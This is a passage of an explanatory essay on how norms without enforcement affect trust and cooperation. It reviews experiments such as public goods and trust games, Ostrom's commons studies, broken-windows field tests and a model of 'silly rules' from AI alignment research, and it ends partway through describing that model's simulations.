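# How norms without enforcement erode trust among AI agents and humans

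## What trust, norms and enforcement are

A residents' association asks every household to pay yearly dues for the upkeep of a shared garden. Nobody checks who has paid, and anyone can use the garden. Many households may pay anyway, out of habit or a sense of fairness, but a household that doesn't pay loses nothing.

The dues are an example of an unenforced norm. A norm is a rule that the members of a group expect each other to follow and think they should follow. It is unenforced when breaking it brings no penalty, loss of standing or exclusion. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have extensively studied how people behave under such rules and whether they keep trusting each other. The same questions arise for language-model agents, which are AI systems built on a large language model that act on their own towards a goal. These agents also work under shared rules, with each other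 and with people.

Enforcement requires someone to detect a violation and someone to impose a consequence, called a sanction, such as a fine, a public warning or exclusion from the garden. Neighbours can impose sanctions informally, through gossip or ridicule. Some groups also have an institutional anchor, a standing body or procedure that can judge violations and impose sanctions, such as a court, a guild or the operator of an online platform. The residents' association would have one if it set up a committee with a list of payers and the power to change the lock.

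### Why people follow a norm

Bicchieri (2014) argues in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that people follow a social norm because of what they expect of others. One belief is an empirical expectation that enough of the group follows the norm. The other is a normative expectation that enough of the group thinks they ought to follow it and may sanction them if they do not. People prefer to conform if they hold both beliefs, but not if either is missing. How many people count as "enough" varies by person and by norm.

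Bicchieri predicts that when people's private convictions conflict with what they think the group believes, they will go with the group. A household's own opinion of the dues therefore matters less than what it thinks the group's opinion is. This is why most people find "I did not pay my dues because I know nobody pays" a reasonable excuse. They would not accept the same excuse from a soldier who had killed prisoners, because people treat moral norms as binding whatever others do.

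People can hold one of the two expectations without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the extreme case of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Turnbull described in 1972. They hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch. Taking that trouble makes sense only if they still felt bound by the rule of sharing.

Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game, to show what a norm changes. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. The table ranks the four outcomes from one player's point of view.

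| Outcome | Rank without a norm | Rank with a norm of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Second | Best |
| You defect, the other cooperates | Best | Third |
| Both defect | Third | Second |
| You cooperate, the other defects | Worst | Worst |

Without the norm, defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. The norm makes it better to do what the other player does, so the two stable outcomes are that everyone follows the norm or that nobody does.

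In Bicchieri's explanation, sanctions move the lone defector from best to third place. If the norm isn't enforced, the right-hand column should therefore shift back towards the left-hand one. This may not happen, because some people accept that others have a right to expect compliance, and guilt then deters them as a fine would. Many people seem to be like this. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the baseline versions, 55–70% followed an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves. According to *If others abide by the rule, I follow suit* (Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, 2021), people follow even plainly arbitrary rules simply because they are in force, but the average person becomes more inclined to break a rule as more of their peers break it.

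Some rules, called conventions, need no sanctions because everyone wants to do what the others do. A driver who switches to the wrong side of the road is immediately in danger, and a person who invents a private language has nobody to talk to. An empirical expectation is therefore enough to keep a convention going. Paying dues is different because a household that breaks the rule gains at the others' expense. So if a group settles on a common greeting without enforcement, that is little evidence that it could maintain a garden without enforcement.

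A norm can be enforced even if no one is ever penalized. Suppose the association changes the lock each spring and gives new keys only to households that have paid. If everyone pays, no one is locked out, and the list of penalties is as empty as it was in the garden where no one checked. The gardens differ in what would happen to a household that did not pay, and in what the households believe would happen. A credible threat (roughly, one where the expected penalty outweighs the gain from breaking the rule) rarely has to be carried out. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher has to find a violation and see what followed or, as experimenters do, deliberately add and remove the penalty.

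### When trusting pays

Trust means making oneself vulnerable to another party's choice because one expects that party to behave well. Trustworthiness means behaving well when trusted. *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (Yamagishi, Kanazawa et al., 2005) gives the example of a theatregoer who asks a stranger to watch a coat left on a seat. The theatregoer keeps both coat and seat if the stranger is honest, but would have done better to take the coat along if the stranger is not.

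Now suppose the owner hands the coat to a cloakroom attendant, whom the theatre would dismiss for stealing it. The owner may expect the same good behaviour, but for a different reason. Assurance means expecting good behaviour because the other party would be punished for bad behaviour, whatever its character. The distinction comes from *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), a survey study that also examined whether people used to assured relationships trust strangers less. In daily life, people usually rely on a mix of trust and assurance. When enforcement disappears, so does the assurance that rested on it, and people must either trust the other party or avoid dealing with it.

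The sociologist Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treated the decision to trust as a bet. In one of his cases, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned a manager at the London merchant bank Hambros. The owner needed £200,000 within half an hour because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release the owner's ship without it. The manager arranged the money immediately, without a contract or any paperwork. The possible loss was clearer than the possible gain in future business, and the main unknown was whether the shipowner would repay.

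Call the gain from well-placed trust G, the loss from betrayal L, and the probability of good behaviour p. On average, trusting brings pG − (1 − p)L. This is more than zero when

p > L / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 30, the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. Someone who puts the probability at 0.8 gains 2 on average by trusting (8 minus 6), while someone who puts it at 0.7 loses 2 (7 minus 9). So a small fall in expectations can end trust if it crosses the threshold. With G = 30 and L = 10, the threshold would be 0.25, and the same fall would not change the decision.

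In the formula, a third party can help in two ways. A credible sanction raises p because it gives the other party a reason to behave, and a guarantor lowers L. The bank in Amsterdam paid the shipyard because Hambros would owe the bank the money if the shipowner defaulted. In the numerical example, a guarantor who promised to cover 20 of the 30 would lower the threshold to 0.5.

Coleman's rule assumes that people neither like nor dislike risk, but real people seem to want better odds when the outcome depends on another person than when it depends on chance. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reviews an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser in which participants could keep a safe 10 or take a risk that paid 15 if it went well and 8 if it went badly. Under Coleman's rule, the threshold for taking the risk is a 2/7 chance, or about 0.29, that it goes well. Participants stated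 the lowest probability they would accept, and it was higher when another person's choice decided the outcome than when a lottery did. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called this difference betrayal aversion. Because of it, Coleman's rule probably understates how much good behaviour people need to expect before they trust.

### Two games

Much of the evidence on norms and trust comes from two laboratory games played for real money. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) used the versions below with 7,236 people in six countries.

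In the public goods game, four players receive 10 units each and decide how much to put into a joint project. The experimenter multiplies the total contribution by 1.6 and splits the result equally among the four players, regardless of how much each contributed. Each unit a player puts in therefore returns 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to that player.

- If all four contribute everything, each ends with 16.
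- If nobody contributes, each keeps 10.
- If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three end with 12 each and the fourth with 22.

The fourth player is a free rider, who benefits from the others' cooperation without contributing. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as they expect enough others to. Kovacs and colleagues measured this by asking participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 10.

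The trust game has two players who move in turn. In an early version by the economist Kreps, described by Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, both players get nothing if the first declines to trust. If the first player trusts and the second honours that trust, each gets $10. If the second abuses it, the second gets $15 and the first loses $5. Here G is 10 and L is 5, so the first player gains on average by trusting if the chance of honest treatment is above one third.

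*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the version of the trust game now in general use, which was designed to exclude reputation, contracts and threats of punishment. In the form that Kovacs and colleagues used, both players start with 10 units. The first player, the trustor, sends any part of this to the second, the trustee, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then returns as much or as little as they like. If the trustor sends all 10, the trustee has 40. The trustee can then return 20, which leaves both players with twice what they started with, or keep all 40 and leave the trustor with nothing.

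In the six countries, trustors sent 60% of their money on average, and trustees returned 34% of what they had available. A purely selfish trustee would return nothing, and a selfish trustor who foresaw this would send nothing. Strangers therefore show a good deal of trust even without enforcement, and any claim that unenforced norms erode trust must use that level, not zero, as its baseline.

### From a missing penalty to withheld trust

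The claim that unenforced norms erode trust is really a chain of five steps:

1. Breaking the norm brings no penalty.
2. More members break it.
3. Other members see the violations, or hear about them.
4. They lower their expectations of how others will behave.
5. They withhold trust.

Trust can survive a lack of enforcement in several ways. People who follow rules out of respect for them may keep doing so without a penalty, so there are few violations to see. Violations may also stay hidden. If the garden association never publishes its accounts, households may believe for years that everybody pays, and trust each other more than they should. Even when people do expect less of each other, they stop trusting only if their expectations fall below the threshold, which depends on the stakes. A resident who has learned that half the street does not pay may still lend a neighbour a ladder but no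 longer leave them a house key.

The chain can also reinforce itself. In *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025), participants had strong incentives to break a rule and saw how their peers had behaved. Examples of violation led to further violations. This is good evidence that step 3 leads back to step 2, but it concerns compliance rather than trust. A person who copies a rule-breaker may have lost faith in others, or may only have learned that breaking the rule is an option.

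Many experiments measure compliance with a rule or contributions to a common pot, and the results are then treated as evidence about trust. But a player in a public goods game who is certain that the other three will contribute may keep everything and collect the 22 units, so a low contribution doesn't always mean low trust. People also cooperate with partners they do not trust, because they fear a penalty or are generous. Even the trust game does not isolate trust. In an experiment by Cox that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi review, trustors sent $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63 in a version where the recipient could send nothing back, so well over half of the amount sent in the ordinary game may have reflected generosity. Kovacs and colleagues likewise found that the best predictor of how much people sent was how much they gave away in a separate game with no possible return.

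The prisoner's dilemma is worse in this respect because a player has no way to cooperate while distrusting the other, so defecting out of fear looks the same as defecting out of greed. Yamagishi and colleagues point out this problem. They therefore built a repeated version that measured trust separately from cooperation. To measure trust, they let players raise or lower their own stakes by a tenth of the starting amount before each round after the first, which made the players more or less dependent on what their partner did. The players then chose whether to cooperate.

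In six studies with this kind of design, cooperation was very high, sometimes about 95%, and higher than in comparable games without the extra decision. Players could begin by cooperating at low stakes, where they would lose little if betrayed, and make themselves more dependent once their partner had cooperated in return. Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that cooperation leads to trust, rather than the reverse. If they are right, a fall in cooperation means trust is likely to fall later, even in experiments that didn't measure trust.

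## How cooperation declines among people when violations cost nothing

When people play the public goods game for several rounds and nobody can penalise free riders, they usually contribute less and less. Economists have seen this across many groups and versions of the game. Conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do and less when others don't, account for much of the decline.

### The decline in numbers

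Suppose four players each receive 20 tokens every round. As in the version described earlier, each token given to the joint project returns 0.4 tokens to every player. Three players are simple conditional cooperators. They give all 20 tokens in the first round, and after that each gives the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round. The fourth player never gives anything.

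In round 1, each conditional cooperator sees the others give 20, 20 and 0, an average of 13.3, and so gives 13.3 in round 2. The others' contributions are then 13.3, 13.3 and 0, an average of 8.9, so each gives 8.9 in round 3. The three cooperators' contributions fall by a third each round.

| Round | Each conditional cooperator gives | Each conditional cooperator earns | The free rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
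| 1 | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 22.7 | 36 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 21.8 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 21.2 | 27.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20.1 | 20.6 |

If all four had given everything, each would have earned 32 in every round. The free rider earns more than that in the first two rounds and less from round 3 on. By round 10, the three conditional cooperators behave almost exactly like the free rider, and someone who saw only that round would probably conclude that nobody in the group had ever wanted to contribute.

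In this example the free rider causes the whole decline. Four players who all started at 20 and matched each other would stay at 20 forever, but cooperation in real groups breaks down more easily.

### Why willing cooperators give less each round

One early theory was that cooperation declines because players need a few rounds to learn that free riding earns them more. But the economist James Andreoni found in 1988 that people start cooperating again when the experimenter restarts the game, which they would have no reason to do if they had only learned to free ride. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested other explanations. People might grow more pessimistic about each other as the game goes on. Free riders might cause the others to give less, as in the table. Or conditional cooperators might not fully match what others give.

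Fischbacher and Gächter had 140 students in Zurich do two tasks. In one, they filled in a table with what they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, the method Kovacs and colleagues later used. The entries could affect their earnings, so they had a reason to answer honestly. In the other task, they played ten rounds with the same stakes as in the example above. In each round they also guessed how much the others would give, and earned a small bonus if they were right or nearly right. The groups changed at random after every round and everyone was anonymous, so players could not build a reputation. Half of the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds, and the order did not significantly affect the answers.

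Going by the tables, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders who entered zero throughout. Another 12% gave more as others gave more, up to a point, and then gave less. The remaining 10% fitted no pattern.

Contributions fell in all six sessions. They started at 8 tokens on average and dropped by about 0.6 tokens per round. People's expectations of what others would give fell as well, but the average contribution was nearly always a bit below the average expectation.

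To find out which explanation was right, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions:

- When every simulated player exactly matched their own expectations, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens, even though the players revised those expectations in the way the real students had. Growing pessimism therefore did not start the decline.
- When the simulated players followed the students' own tables instead, contributions fell, and the simulation tracked the real results closely.
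- When every simulated player followed the same average table, contributions fell at much the same pace, but levelled off towards the end.

In the average table, a player gives 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for each token that the others give on average. If everyone begins at 8 and expects the others to repeat what they just did, contributions fall to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settle at about 1.7. The free riders' zeros pull the average down, which speeds up the decline. But contributions would still fall from 8 towards 2.8 without free riders, because the other students would add only about 0.55 tokens for each token from the others.

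The real decline was slower than this because people change their expectations gradually. The students put a weight of roughly 0.57 on what they had expected and 0.42 on what they had just seen. A student who expected 10 tokens and saw 5 would expect about 8 in the next round.

The tables only roughly predicted what individual students did. Students gave more than their own tables implied, especially in the early rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that the students may have been trying to raise everybody's expectations, even though they kept meeting new people.

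The students' stated expectations are this experiment's closest measure of trust. They fell because contributions fell, which supports the idea that when there are no penalties, people first behave worse and others then trust them less. However, nobody had told the students that they should contribute, so a student who gave nothing broke at most an unspoken norm. People might take an explicit agreement or rule more seriously.

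### Agreements with and without fines

Thomas Hobbes thought that covenants without the sword were only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* by letting people make agreements about a shared resource, with and without the power to fine each other.

Eight players divided their tokens between a safe activity with a fixed return and a shared resource, comparable to a fishery. The first tokens put into the resource earned a good return, but each additional token earned less. The group would earn the most by putting in 36 tokens in total. Selfish players would put in 8 each, or 64 in total, which would give the group only 39% of the largest possible gain.

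*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) reports results for players who received 25 tokens per round. The yields below are percentages of the largest possible gain. Players had to pay a fee to fine someone, and the third column subtracts all fees and fines.

| What players could do | Yield | Yield after fees and fines | How often players broke agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% | No agreements |
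| Talk once | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% | No agreements |
| Talk once and fine each other | 85% | 67% | Not given |
| Talk, then vote to allow fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |

Players who could neither talk nor fine each other did worse than selfish players would have. A single conversation more than doubled the yield, even though players could not punish anyone for breaking the agreement, did not know who had broken it, and had no later meeting at which to complain. They still broke the agreement about a quarter of the time. Hobbes was too pessimistic about unenforced agreements, at least in small groups that meet face to face.

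Groups that talked before every round did better still, perhaps partly because talking gave them a weak form of enforcement. They could see from the total that someone had cheated, and although they didn't know who, they could scold the whole group, which Ostrom counts as a verbal sanction.

Talking probably helped players do more than work out the best number of tokens together. In an experiment that Ostrom reviews, Moir told players which strategy would earn the group the most, and they changed their behaviour for only one round. According to Ostrom, players also need to make promises to each other and see most of the group keep them, which allows them to gain trust. This is plausible, but the experiments measured yields and broken agreements and did not measure trust separately.

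The temptation to break an unenforced agreement also affected how well it worked. When players received 10 tokens per round instead of 25, groups that talked before every round reached 99% of the largest possible gain. A cheater with 10 tokens can't take much. Ostrom compares the two situations to farmers who share a forest and have either handsaws or chainsaws.

Fines alone were a poor substitute for conversation. They raised the yield from 21% to 37%, but players spent so much on fining each other that only 9% was left. Some seem to have fined people they suspected of fining them. After a conversation, fines raised the yield to 85%, or 67% after costs. The fines may not fully explain this increase, because players who could fine each other could also see how many tokens each anonymous member had put in.

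Groups that voted for fines did best, and they kept nearly everything they earned because they seldom had to fine anyone. Their 93% is hard to interpret, though, because groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

### Stated rules with weak penalties

The players who shared a resource made their own agreements, but laws and workplace rules usually come from someone else. Galbiati and Vertova (2008), in *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*, examined the effect of such a rule by itself. They varied the minimum contribution required in a public goods game while keeping the monetary incentives the same. People gave more on average when the required minimum was higher.

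Even so, the rule did not stop contributions from declining over the rounds, although the level of the minimum affected how fast they fell. Contributions recovered for a while when Galbiati and Vertova unexpectedly raised the minimum during the game, but continued to fall as before when they lowered it.

In a companion experiment, Galbiati and Vertova (2007) found that a stated minimum gives conditional cooperators a shared expectation of what others will likely contribute, and makes people more willing to contribute regardless of what they expect others to give. The shared expectation is probably fragile, because once players have seen others give less than the minimum, that behavior is a better guide to future contributions than the rule. Raising the minimum could create a new shared expectation that lasts until players see how others respond, which would explain why the recovery was temporary.

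Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, tested whether a penalty raises contributions even if it is too small to make free riding unprofitable. Students in groups of three received 20 points each, and every point put into a joint project returned 0.5 points to each member. The rule required everyone to contribute all 20. A student who kept all 20 gained 10 points, because contributing them would have returned only 10 to that student. A severe penalty of 14 points wiped out this gain, but a mild penalty of 4 did not.

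Tyran and Feld imposed the penalty in one version of the experiment and let each group vote on whether to have it in another. The table gives the average contribution as a percentage of the full 20 points.

| Penalty | Imposed | Accepted by vote | Rejected by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – | – |
| Mild (4 points) | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| Severe (14 points) | 93% | 96% | 15% |

A mild penalty imposed on a group made no statistically significant difference to contributions, but members contributed far more when their group had voted for the same penalty. The published version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006), reached the same conclusion.

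Here Tyran and Feld could check whether contributions were higher under the penalty only because cooperative people had voted for it, which was the problem with the voting groups at the shared resource. They asked everyone in advance what they would contribute for each possible result of the vote. Those who voted for the mild penalty said they would contribute 62% if it passed and 17% if it failed, compared with 68% and 23% among those who voted against it. Opponents of the rule were therefore at least as willing as its supporters to follow it if the group adopted it.

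The vote seems to have worked by changing what people expected of each other. Students expected the other two members to contribute about 25% of the full amount when neither supported the penalty, and about 95% when both did. People who expected more also gave more, as conditional cooperators would.

These expectations were too high. Supporters gave only 62% on average when the mild penalty passed, and 42% of members of groups that adopted it did not contribute in full. The students played just once and learned the results at the end, so they could not react. If they had played again, many would have been disappointed and might well have given less. The experiment is good evidence that a vote can raise cooperation at the start, but not that the effect lasts. It was also small, with 42 students in the version with imposed penalties and 60 in the one with votes.

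### People who obey anyway

In the evidence so far, people readily broke rules when it paid to do so. *Why People Follow Rules*, a large online study with a baseline compliance rate of 55–70%, is the best evidence that many people comply anyway. In the main task, participants moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light and over a finishing line. They began with 20 money units, worth $1 in total, and lost one per second. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for the green light, which came after 12 seconds. Waiting cost participants roughly half of what they could have earned. They were alone and anonymous, and jumping the light harmed nobody and brought no penalty.

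Some participants seem to have waited simply because they respected the rule. Gächter and colleagues asked people whether they would wait if different shares of the other participants did. About 20% would wait no matter what others did, 34% would never wait, and 31% would wait if enough others did. The rest showed no consistent pattern. Overall, 28.5% would wait if hardly anyone else did, and 56% would if nearly everyone did.

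Gächter and colleagues then let participants watch between one and six others do the task. Among participants who watched no one, 77% waited at the light on their second attempt. Seeing others obey made little difference. Seeing one person in a group of two or more jump the light lowered compliance by about 8 percentage points. When all six jumped it, compliance fell to 55%.

Some of this effect persisted when participants did the task again alone. The more violations they had seen, the more likely they were to jump the light themselves. Still, at least 58% waited in every version of this final attempt.

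In a separate experiment, Gächter and colleagues introduced penalties. A 10% chance of losing all earnings from the task barely raised compliance, from 61% to 62%. A 90% chance raised it to 78%. The weak penalty was about as ineffective as the mild penalty that Tyran and Feld imposed, but unlike Tyran and Feld's participants, most people at the traffic light were already following the rule.

### Why the results differ

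In the public goods game, contributors earn less whenever another player keeps their own tokens, so conditional cooperators may cut their contributions to avoid being exploited. People in the traffic light task have no such motive, because someone who waits at the light loses nothing when another person jumps it.

Rules can hold up even when violations harm someone. In one version of the traffic light task, jumping the light cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and compliance was about 7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version. Participants seem to have cared about the harm, but they lost nothing themselves when others broke the rule, so this version did not test how they would react to being exploited.

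The number of rounds also matters. Participants in the traffic light experiment observed others only once before deciding, whereas in the public goods game each fall in contributions could cause another. Gächter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for research on how compliance develops when people observe each other repeatedly.

A rough calculation assumes that everyone keeps responding to the most recent behaviour of others, and that compliance rises in a straight line with the share who obeyed. Compliance would eventually settle at about 40% if people behaved as they said they would, and at about 75% if they behaved as they did after watching others. The same method applied to the average table from the Zurich students gives a contribution of 1.7 tokens out of 20, or about 8%. These figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that repetition alone would not make compliance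 at the traffic light collapse as contributions do.

Another possible reason for the gap is that participants at the traffic light had an explicit rule and the Zurich students did not. But Galbiati and Vertova's players also had an explicit rule, in a public goods game, and their contributions still declined, which is evidence against this being the main reason. Being exploited by violators is the more likely cause, though no experiment here varied it alone.

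The unpaid garden dues are much closer to the public goods game than to the traffic light. Households that pay bear the cost of those that don't, and they face the same decision every year. Most may pay at first, as the traffic light results suggest, and the residents' association could get more to pay by discussing the dues or voting on them. But if some households stop paying and the others find out, the experiments give little reason to expect the remaining goodwill to sustain payments for long.

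## What observers learn from a violation that goes unpunished

Suppose a resident who pays the garden dues sees a neighbour on the lawn who the whole street knows has never paid. Several other members walk past and say nothing. The resident already knew about the neighbour, but now learns that the others didn't object. They may not have paid either, may not care, or may think objecting is somebody else's job. In each case, probably nobody will object to the next household that stops paying.

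In most of the experiments so far, participants learned exactly what others had contributed. People outside a laboratory usually see only a few incidents and have to infer from these how the rest of the group behaves.

### How far one sighting should lower confidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how much a single incident can matter. Say the resident is 80% sure that the association enforces the dues. If it does, the chance of seeing an unpunished violation on any one visit to the garden is 0.1, because even a diligent committee misses some. If it does not, the chance is 0.6. The resident then sees one, and the probability that the association enforces the dues becomes

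(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4.

An unpunished violation is six times as likely without enforcement as with it, so each one the resident sees divides the odds that the norm is enforced by six. The first has cut the resident's confidence in enforcement from 80% to 40%, and a second would cut it to 10%.

Confidence recovers more slowly than it falls. A visit without such a sighting has a probability of 0.9 if the association enforces the dues and 0.4 if it does not, so it multiplies the odds of enforcement by only 2.25. After one sighting, one uneventful visit raises the resident's confidence to 60%, two raise it to 77% and three to 88%.

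These results depend on how much observers can see. If the association sends its fines by post, punished violations will often look unpunished to a passer-by. If the 0.1 rises to 0.4 as a result, the same sighting lowers confidence from 80% to only 73%. The calculation also counts every sighting as independent evidence, but seeing the same neighbour on the lawn twice in a week is weaker evidence about the group than seeing two different neighbours.

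The loss of confidence can be enough to end trust. Suppose members keep their word 90% of the time when the association enforces its rules and 50% of the time when it does not. After seeing one violation go unpunished, the resident lowers the estimated probability that a given member will keep their word from 0.82 to 0.66. In the earlier example, trusting was worthwhile only if this probability was above 0.75, so the resident should stop relying on members in general, including those who have always paid. Strictly speaking, the resident has lost assurance rather than trust, because the expectation rested on the penalty. The resident can still trust a friend whose honesty they know first-hand.

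### What a light penalty can signal

Weak enforcement is a bad sign in this example, but it can also be a good one. Van der Weele (2012), in *The Signaling Power of Sanctions in Social Dilemmas*, modelled a society of egoists and conditional cooperators in which people do not know which type they will meet. The government, which knows how common each type is, sets the penalty for failing to cooperate. High penalties are costly, so a government that expects most people to cooperate anyway has little reason to set one. Citizens can work this out, so they take a heavy penalty as a sign that there are many egoists and a light one as a sign that there are few.

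An earlier version, *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems* (2007), gives an example in which two people get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at one extra point, and anyone who defects loses g as a penalty.

With these numbers, egoists cooperate only if the penalty g is at least 1. Conditional cooperators cooperate if they think the chance that the other person will cooperate is at least 1 − g. A penalty of 0.2 therefore won't deter an egoist, but it is enough for a conditional cooperator who is 80% sure the other person will cooperate.

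Suppose citizens don't know how many conditional cooperators there are, but know that the government sets a light penalty only if the share is above 60% (an illustrative cutoff). If they see a light penalty, they can infer that the share is between 60% and 100%, or 80% on average, which is just enough for the penalty of 0.2 to work. If they could infer nothing from the penalty, they would expect a share of 50%, and it would take a penalty of 0.5 to make conditional cooperators cooperate. If they saw a heavy penalty, they would expect a share of about 30%, and would all still cooperate, but out of fear of the penalty.

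*Sanctions that signal*, by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, reports an experiment that found some support for this idea. Participants played a game in which the lowest effort in the group determined what everyone earned. In one version the experimenter introduced penalties, and in another a participant who knew how hard the others had worked before chose whether to introduce them. Cooperative participants took it as a bad sign when that participant chose a penalty.

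There is little reason to conclude that the garden association is better off without penalties. A light penalty reassures people only if they believe the authority knows how many violators there are and would act if there were more. A resident who keeps meeting non-payers on the lawn has direct evidence against that belief. Van der Weele's model also doesn't cover rules that are announced but not enforced, because the government in it carries out every penalty it announces.

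### Graffiti, litter and stolen envelopes

Visible violations may also affect how people treat other rules. According to the "broken windows" theory of crime, signs of disorder such as litter and vandalism encourage more disorder and petty crime. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg tested this in six field experiments, mostly in the Dutch city of Groningen (*The Spreading of Disorder*, 2008). They made the same place orderly or disorderly, and a hidden observer counted how many passers-by broke a different rule in each condition.

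| Place | Sign of disorder | Violation counted | Orderly | Disorderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alley with parked bicycles | Graffiti near a sign forbidding it | Littering with a flyer | 33% | 69% |
| Car park | Bicycles locked to a fence despite a ban | Using a closed entrance to avoid a 200-metre detour | 27% | 82% |
| Supermarket car park | Shopping trolleys left standing around | Littering with a flyer | 30% | 58% |
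| Bicycle shed at a station | Sound of illegal fireworks | Littering with a flyer | 52% | 80% |
| Letterbox | Graffiti | Stealing an envelope with a visible €5 note | 13% | 27% |
| Letterbox | Litter | Stealing an envelope with a visible €5 note | 13% | 25% |

The experiments measured violations, not trust. Keizer and colleagues doubt that passers-by were estimating their chances of getting caught. The police in Groningen generally tolerate littering, so seeing graffiti gives people no new information about the risk of a fine for dropping a flyer. Litter is equally poor evidence that the police ignore theft. They suggest instead that seeing others behave badly weakens a person's wish to behave properly, so convenience and greed have more influence. If so, violations can spread without anyone first losing confidence in enforcement.

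That argument deals with the police, however, and strangers can also scold a litterer. Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, proposed that people use disorder as a cheap clue to how likely others are to object. They repeated two of the Groningen experiments in Munich, with some changes, and added one on jaywalking:

- At two student dormitories, 35% of cyclists littered when the bicycle park was clean and 54% when it was full of rubbish.
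- At pedestrian lights, 18% crossed on red when nobody else did, compared with 45% when they saw someone else do it.
- When an envelope with money in it lay in front of a letterbox, 19% of passers-by posted it if the surroundings were tidy and 12% if there were two wrecked bicycles nearby. The share who stole it rose from 13% to 20%.

When the envelope held €5, the wrecked bicycles raised the theft rate from 10% to 21%. The effect was weaker with €10 and absent with €100. Keuschnigg and Wolbring infer that people rely on such clues for small matters but think harder about the consequences when more is at stake.

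They also compared places where residents had closer or weaker ties. Littering doubled from 24% to 48% in the close-knit dormitory, but rose only from 46% to 62% in the other, which was not a statistically significant increase. Bayes' rule predicts something like this. The sighting that took the resident from 80% to 40% would take someone who began at 10% to about 2%, because that person had little confidence to lose. But the comparison is weak evidence, since it involved just two dormitories and the pattern was reversed for theft.

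There are good reasons to think the Groningen figures are too high. The critique *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014) describes the studies as quasi-experiments, comparisons that don't assign people to groups at random. The theft results also rest on few thefts. The percentages imply that about 9 of 71 people stole the envelope when everything was clean and 18 of 72 when there was litter, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

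*Revisiting Broken Windows* (Volker, 2017), the largest replication, reports 84 field experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods. Disorder had a smaller effect than the original studies had suggested, and it varied with the neighbourhood and the person. Visible violations probably make other small violations more likely, but the doubling seen in Groningen is not a good guide to the size of the effect.

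### Trivial rules as a cheap test of enforcement

If members of a group can learn whether it punishes theft only by waiting for a theft, they learn late and after serious harm. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that rules of no practical use can provide the same information with little harm. They call a rule silly if breaking it harms nobody directly, and important if breaking it harms someone directly.

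One example comes from the Awá, a group of hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, using only dark feathers. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and shot 9. Others mocked the one man who used bright feathers and made his arrows far too long, and he did not socialize with the rest of the village. Anyone who saw how he was treated could learn that the group enforces its rules, without anybody going hungry.

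To test the idea, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model of a group whose members keep deciding whether to stay. Some members are punishers, who always act against violations, and the rest never do. Nobody knows how many punishers there are. Each round runs as follows:

1. Every member decides whether to stay or to leave for good. Leaving brings a payoff of zero from then on.
2. The remaining members meet in random pairs. One is the potential victim and the other a bystander.
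3. An outsider has the chance to break a rule, and does so unless the bystander is a punisher.
4. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when the outsider does not. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.

All the violations in this model go unpunished, because the outsider can tell in advance who would punish. Members estimate the share of punishers in the group by counting, so 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers give an estimate of 60%. Ignoring costs, staying in the group is worthwhile if the true share is above half.

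Silly rules add encounters without reducing the number of important ones. If nine in ten encounters involve silly rules, a member can observe ten bystanders for each time something is at stake. When observation is free, more silly rules are always better. If only one encounter in 10,000 were important, a member could watch 100 encounters at almost no risk and then make a well-informed decision.

Enforcing pointless rules takes effort, so the model subtracts a small amount from punishers' payoffs in every encounter for showing that they are willing to punish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings, in three situations.

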